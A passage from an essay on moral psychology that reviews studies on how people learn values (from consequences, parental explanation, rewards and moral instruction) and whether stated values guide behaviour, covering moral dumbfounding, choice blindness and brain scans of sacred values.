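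The effect is small, about three extra repetitions in every hundred choices. This may be partly because the chances of a good outcome kept drifting, so past results were a poor guide. Participants may also have learned about the tracks, or even the keys they pressed, rather than about rules and consequences. Tahmasebi and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the earlier evidence of learning across different dilemmas, but they can't rule it out here.

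Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues found in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* that people relied more on stored values when learning to avoid harming another person than when learning to avoid harm to themselves.

#### What the outcomes could teach

These experiments show that consequences changed how people pursued their values, which is different from changing the values themselves. Participants learned from which results seemed morally better to them, so they already had some standard for judging those results. Someone who learns that breaking promises often saves lives may break more of them because she cares about lives, but the experiments don't explain why she cares.

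The consequences in the wagon task were also imaginary, and participants had to understand the story before a colleague's escape could seem like good news. Their concepts therefore played a large part in making an event on the screen rewarding, as Millidge's idea of pseudo-primary rewards would suggest. Someone who thinks reward comes first could reply that people care about an imaginary colleague because real people's distress and relief have affected them since childhood.

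*A computational theory of learning moral weights* proposes that people can also learn whose welfare matters through consequences. In its model, a person gives more weight to strangers if considering their welfare has led to better results than she expected. Part of w would then come from experience. Simulations of the theory include agents in markets, which reward cooperation with strangers.

Learning from a consequence also depends on noticing it. In the talk announced by UC Irvine, Lieder planned to show that people learn to give distant others more consideration by attending to how their past actions have affected those others. Parents similarly try to direct a child's attention when they point out who she has hurt.

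### Explaining and punishing

The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished between parents who explain how an act affects other people and parents who rely on punishment, threats or force. A father who explains might say, "He's crying because it was his turn." Hoffman argued that explaining makes a child notice the other child's distress and her own part in it, so that she feels guilty, while punishment makes her think about what will happen to her. Research in this tradition has generally found that children whose parents explain show more signs of having made moral rules their own, such as feeling guilty or obeying when nobody is watching.

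On Hoffman's theory, the explanation works partly by making the child feel bad, so its success may not favour words over reward as much as it seems to. The explanation draws her attention to the crying boy, and her sympathy for him acts as a penalty. Punishment is also a penalty, but it may teach her only not to grab when her father is in the room.

The findings are also mostly correlations, and children influence how their parents treat them. Suppose that there are 100 easy-going children and 100 defiant ones. Parents mainly explain things to 80 of the easy-going children and 40 of the defiant ones, and punish the rest. If 70 per cent of easy-going children and 30 per cent of defiant ones own up to breaking a vase, whatever their parents do, the results are:

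| Parents mainly | Easy-going | Defiant | Children who own up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 80 | 40 | 68 of 120 (57%) |
| Punish | 20 | 60 | 32 of 80 (40%) |

In this example, explaining appears to make children more honest but has no effect. Genes could create a similar false impression, since considerate parents may both explain more and have children who are considerate by temperament. Parents who explain may also be warmer or have more time.

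A better test would be to train randomly chosen parents to explain more, and then observe how their children behave when alone. To separate the effect of words from the effect of sympathy, researchers could ask some parents to explain the rule without mentioning the victim, and others to point out the victim's feelings without stating a rule.

### Toys for helping

Parents can also offer prizes, but these sometimes backfire. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) studied 20-month-old toddlers, who will often help an adult by handing over something he can't reach. Some toddlers received a toy for helping, some received praise and some nothing. Later, when no more toys were offered, those who had earned toys helped less than those who had received nothing. Praise didn't have this effect.

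The simplest form of the update rule doesn't predict this. Suppose helping is worth 0.5 to a toddler and a toy adds 1. The learned value of helping would settle at 0.5 without toys and 1.5 with them. Once the toys stopped, it would fall from 1.5 towards 0.5 but never below it, so the toddlers who had earned toys should have kept helping at least as much as the others.

The result doesn't refute theories about internal reward, however, because a prize is not itself a reward in the sense those theories use. A toddler who expects a toy and doesn't get one may be disappointed, which could count as a penalty for helping. Or the toy may have drawn her attention away from the adult's pleasure, which had been rewarding her until then. If this lowered the reward of helping itself from 0.5 to 0.2, she would end up helping less than a child who had never seen a toy. She may also have come to see helping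 as a kind of trade, which would be a change in f brought about by experience in a child who knows few words.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether moral instruction changes what adults do. They assigned students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic in small groups. The researchers then used receipts from campus restaurants to see what the students bought. Those who had studied meat ethics bought meat somewhat less often than before, while the others didn't change. The same researchers later reported a similar result in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*.

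Receipts are much better evidence than students' own reports, which might only show what students thought their teachers wanted to hear. But receipts don't cover what students ate at home. It is also unclear which part of the teaching had the effect. A student could have been convinced by the argument, upset by the video or keen to impress classmates who had given up meat, and the last two explanations involve reward.

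Under Cushman's theory, we would expect the argument to have a limited effect even if it convinced everyone. Suppose that a salad has a value of 0.3 to every student, and that the argument lowers the value of a burger by 0.4. A student whose past enjoyment has given burgers a stored value of 0.6 now values one at 0.2 and buys the salad. A student with a stored value of 0.9 now values a burger at 0.5 and buys it, though she agrees that she shouldn't.

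The students also didn't need to acquire a new value. Most of them presumably already accepted that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, and the article, by the philosopher James Rachels, argues that meat production violates this principle. Instruction of this kind can change behaviour by showing people that something they already care about applies to what they eat. To find out whether such instruction can also create a new concern, researchers would have to teach a principle that students didn't already hold, and check months later whether they would give anything up for it.

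## Whether the values people state are the ones that guide them

A student who accepts that eating meat is wrong and then buys a burger has stated one value and acted on another. Millidge attributes such gaps to temptation, old habits and inconsistent valences, and the case of the patient EVR shows how wide they can become after a brain injury. But stated values could still influence people's behavior in these cases. It would be a more serious problem for the verbal account if people judged and acted on some other basis and used their stated values only to justify themselves afterwards. In that case, verbal concepts could not be the main form in which people store their values, however much children learn from talk.

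Much of the evidence is about people's arguments, but a judgement might guide someone even if her arguments for it don't. A woman could condemn a rigged contract because she recognises it as unfair, and only later think of the argument that honest bidders lost money. The concept of unfairness would have guided her even though the argument didn't.

### Running out of reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues made the best-known case that people find reasons for their moral judgements after making them. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) describes interviews with about 30 American students. In one story, an adult brother and sister have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed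 out that the story ruled these out. The share of students who said that what the pair did was OK rose from 20 per cent at first to 32 per cent by the end. The rest kept their judgement, and many said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong.

Haidt thinks that people feel a flash of revulsion, judge the act by that feeling and then look for reasons. This would fit a theory in which innate disgust supplies the penalty. But someone who has always heard that incest is wrong, and never why, would find it just as hard to give reasons. In Millidge's account, a concept can get its bad valence from the words around it without any argument. So even if Haidt is right that reasons come afterwards, people could still have learned the judgement from talk.

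In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) doubted that the students had really run out of reasons. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the pair would keep their secret, 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

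The researchers then interviewed 28 more students, 21 of whom disapproved of the pair. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, most dropped reasons they had given earlier. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed that the story would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm.

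In a final study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. Fourteen believed both that the story was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it hurts someone. Four of them had condemned the pair anyway. In interviews, two of the four resolved the inconsistency by changing an answer, another explained that he had only meant that society disapproves, and the fourth stuck to his judgement without a reason. More disgusted students were more likely to disapprove, but disgust no longer reliably predicted disapproval once the analysis included whether students thought the pair's relationship would suffer.

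These results greatly weaken the claim that people judge without reasons, but they don't show that the reasons came before the judgment. As Royzman and colleagues accept, someone who is already sure that the pair did wrong may infer that it will end badly.

#### Later replications

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, objected that people can agree with a reason that played no part in their judgement. In their example, a man turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend adds that the place will be crowded because of a surfing competition, he readily agrees, though that isn't why he said no.

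The researchers gave the story of the brother and sister to 110 people, and 20 chose the answer that the siblings' behaviour was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers first excluded everyone who had agreed with a reason based on harm or on norms, much as Royzman and colleagues had done. This left 14 people, none of whom had chosen that answer. In a second analysis, they excluded only people who had both agreed with such a reason and mentioned it when explaining their judgement in their own words. This left 52 people, eight of whom had said they couldn't think of a reason.

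The first method also excluded 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with what the pair did. These 12 had accepted a reason for condemning the act but didn't condemn it, so agreeing with a reason is poor evidence of being guided by it. But people don't always write down every reason they have. Even if all eight remaining people judged without reasons, they were only 7 per cent of the sample, far fewer than the original interviews suggested. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) had earlier reported rates of 16 and 20 per cent without these exclusions.

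The response isn't limited to Western countries. In *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 7 of 42 Chinese students and 33 of 181 Indian participants said that the incest was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. However, 47 of the Indian participants said the same about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, where an obvious reason is that the push kills him. Some people who say they can't think of a reason may therefore mean only that they can't answer the counterarguments they have just read.

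McHugh and colleagues suggest that people have trouble giving reasons when they have learned to treat an act as wrong without discussing why. Taboo acts may be examples. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject, without debate, a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. On this explanation, people can learn what is wrong from how others react, with or without words. By contrast, people argue about fairness from early childhood, and most can give some reason for their judgements about it, though those reasons may not have influenced the judgements.

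### Defending the opposite opinion

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to separate people's explanations from their opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. About half saw general principles, and the others saw current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

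Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and uncovered a different set of statements. Two of the statements the researchers then asked about now had the opposite meaning, but the participants' ratings were unchanged. For example, a woman who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed with permitting it.

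The researchers asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and slightly more than half of all reversals went unnoticed. Three raters then judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original marks. They agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their original opinion.

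These explanations can't have been reports of how people reached their answers, because people were defending answers they hadn't given. This is strong evidence that people can produce sincere moral arguments on the spot, but it doesn't show that they always do. People who remember why they hold an opinion may report their reasons correctly when nobody has altered their answers.

Perhaps the participants had no firm opinion on these questions. Suppose a woman gives privacy a weight of 0.8 and safety a weight of 0.6. Her mark reflects only the difference of 0.2, but she cares about both and can argue sincerely for either. She would still hold both values after the trick, even though her stated opinion about surveillance had changed. This plausibly explains many of the moderate answers. But the unnoticed reversals moved people's opinions by an average of 4.4 points, and participants also missed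 nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme answers. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing, though those who were politically active noticed more of the reversals about current controversies.

Participants also had good reason to trust the page, since few people expect a survey's wording to change after they fill it in. The experimenter summed up each answer with a question such as "so you do agree that…?", which may have made some participants doubt their memory. The researchers tried to make corrections easy, and afterwards they asked several times whether participants had suspected anything. They didn't test whether the new opinions lasted or affected what anyone did.

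The experiment counts against theories based on feeling as much as against the verbal account. If a stored feeling about surveillance had determined a woman's original answer, the reversed statement should have felt wrong when she read it aloud. Hall and colleagues make this point and conclude that argument may play a larger part in moral judgement than such theories allow.

### Value questionnaires and behaviour

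A better test of whether stated values guide people is to ask them what they value and see whether their answers predict what they do. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed widely used questionnaires that measure ten broad values, including universalism, which covers social justice and equality.

In a 2003 article, Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with behaviour that would express them, as reported by the people themselves or by others who knew them. Tradition and stimulation were strongly related to the matching behaviour, universalism moderately, and benevolence, which covers helping the people one is close to, only weakly. Bardi and Schwartz suggested that social norms hide some of the link between values and behaviour. If nearly everyone helps a friend move house because it is expected, we learn little about who values helping.

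Even a weak link with individual acts can add up. Suppose that valuing justice correlates at r = 0.2 with each of n = 20 acts, such as returning extra change or speaking up for a colleague, and that the acts correlate with one another at c = 0.1. The correlation between the value and a person's average over all 20 acts is then:

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c) = 0.2 × √20 / √(1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 0.53

The questionnaire would account for 4 per cent of the differences between people in a single act but about 28 per cent of the differences in their average behaviour. A researcher who watched each person only once might wrongly conclude that stated values hardly mattered.

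Still, a correlation between a stated value and behaviour doesn't show that the value caused the behaviour. A man who gives to charity every month may conclude from his giving that he cares about justice and say so on a questionnaire. His answer would then describe his behaviour rather than reveal what guides it. People who report both their values and their behaviour may also make the two match. Measuring values first and observing behaviour later would help, especially in situations that participants haven't faced before.

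### Values that people won't sell

Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, studied how people represent the values they refuse to trade for money. The researchers used brain scans and an auction, with 43 adults, 32 of whom were scanned. The participants read statements such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are willing to kill an innocent human being", along with their opposites. They then chose one statement from each of 62 pairs and said whether they would hypothetically give up their choice for money.

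The auction came last, outside the scanner. For each choice, participants could refuse to sell or name a price from $1 to $100. They then rolled two ten-sided dice to get a number in that range. If the number was above their price, they earned that many dollars and had to sign a document containing the opposite statement. The researchers treated refusals as a sign that a value was sacred. On average, participants put a price on 59 per cent of their choices.

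The refusals show that stated values can affect a choice, but little was at stake. Participants received the average over all 62 items, not the total, so selling one more item at the lowest price added about $50.50 / 62, or 81 cents, to their expected earnings. It may have felt like more, because the instructions told them to value each item at between $1 and $100. Signing also didn't commit them to anything. Someone who refused to sign away her belief in honesty for 81 cents might still lie to keep her job.

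These values were stable, though. When the researchers repeated the questions 6 to 14 months later, participants gave the same answer for 96.4 per cent of the values they had refused to sell. This is consistent with the survey in the park, because a person can answer a question the same way every time and still fail to notice a forged answer. People's refusal to kill the innocent is also more settled than their views on e-mail surveillance.

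#### What the scans can show

The main comparison used scans taken while participants were only reading the statements and didn't know that an auction would follow. Two regions on the left side of the brain were more active for values that people later refused to sell. One was the temporoparietal junction, which other studies have linked to moral judgement. The other was the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people retrieve rules. Areas of the parietal lobes linked to weighing costs and benefits were more active for values that people would sell. Berns and colleagues conclude that people treat sacred values as rules about right and wrong rather than calculating the consequences of following them.

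This inference runs backwards, from an active region to the mental process that made it active. How much we can learn depends on how often other processes activate the same region:

P(rule | active) = P(active | rule) × P(rule) / P(active)

Suppose a brain region is active in 80 per cent of tasks that involve retrieving a rule and 40 per cent of tasks that don't, and that we initially give rule retrieval a probability of 0.5. Seeing activity raises that probability to 0.67. If the region is active in 80 per cent of both kinds of task, the probability stays at 0.5. The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is also involved in language, and the temporoparietal junction in working out what other people believe.

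Berns and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The prefrontal result held when they excluded statements about illegal acts, and it changed little when they controlled for how many associations a concept has. For the temporoparietal junction, they drew on earlier research but also asked participants whether each choice had been a matter of right and wrong or of costs and benefits. The region was more active for choices about right and wrong. But participants answered this question 6 to 14 months after the scan, and the survey in the park gives us reason to doubt people's explanations even of answers they gave minutes before.

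The scans also showed no difference between the two kinds of value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex or the striatum, where a reward theorist would expect one. But the comparison may have hidden a difference, because it combined the statements people chose with the opposites they rejected. Suppose a reward region responds to a believer's "You believe in God" with +1 and to "You do not believe in God" with −1, while her taste in cola produces +0.2 and −0.2. Each pair averages zero, so the comparison would show no difference even though the region responds five times as strongly to her faith. The amygdala, which is involved in fear and other strong emotions, did respond more to the opposites of sacred values, so people were responding emotionally as well as consulting their rules.

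Even if people store sacred values as rules, the rules don't have to be verbal. Berns and colleagues point out that this part of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex also helps people retrieve the meaning of road signs. A driver can learn that a red triangle means danger either by reading a handbook or by watching other drivers slow down, and the brain scan would look much the same.

#### Scans of committed believers

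Later studies scanned people who say they would make great sacrifices for their values. The participants in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* supported a group associated with Al Qaeda. They rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for others. They also answered faster for sacred values and showed less activity in several frontal and parietal regions. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review, reports that Pretus and colleagues also found reduced frontal activity, and interprets both results as a sign that people deliberate less about costs and benefits when a value is sacred.

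One of the less active regions was the inferior frontal gyrus, which makes up much of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Berns and colleagues had found more activity there for sacred values and took it as evidence that people were retrieving rules. One group was reading statements while the other was deciding how much to sacrifice, and few people hold such extreme commitments. But if activity in this region can either rise or fall when a value is sacred, we can't infer much from either result alone about how people store the value.

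The same review reports that when American liberals faced challenges to their strongly held political beliefs, activity increased in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the middle of the frontal lobes. It describes this as consistent with people defending a belief that is part of their identity. This interpretation, too, infers a mental process from activity in a brain region.

Less deliberation doesn't show that a value is a rule, either. Most people would instantly refuse to give up a hand for a dollar, because the loss obviously outweighs the gain. A man who is certain he would fight for his faith might answer just as quickly whether he was following a rule, expecting his friends' admiration or imagining a reward in heaven.
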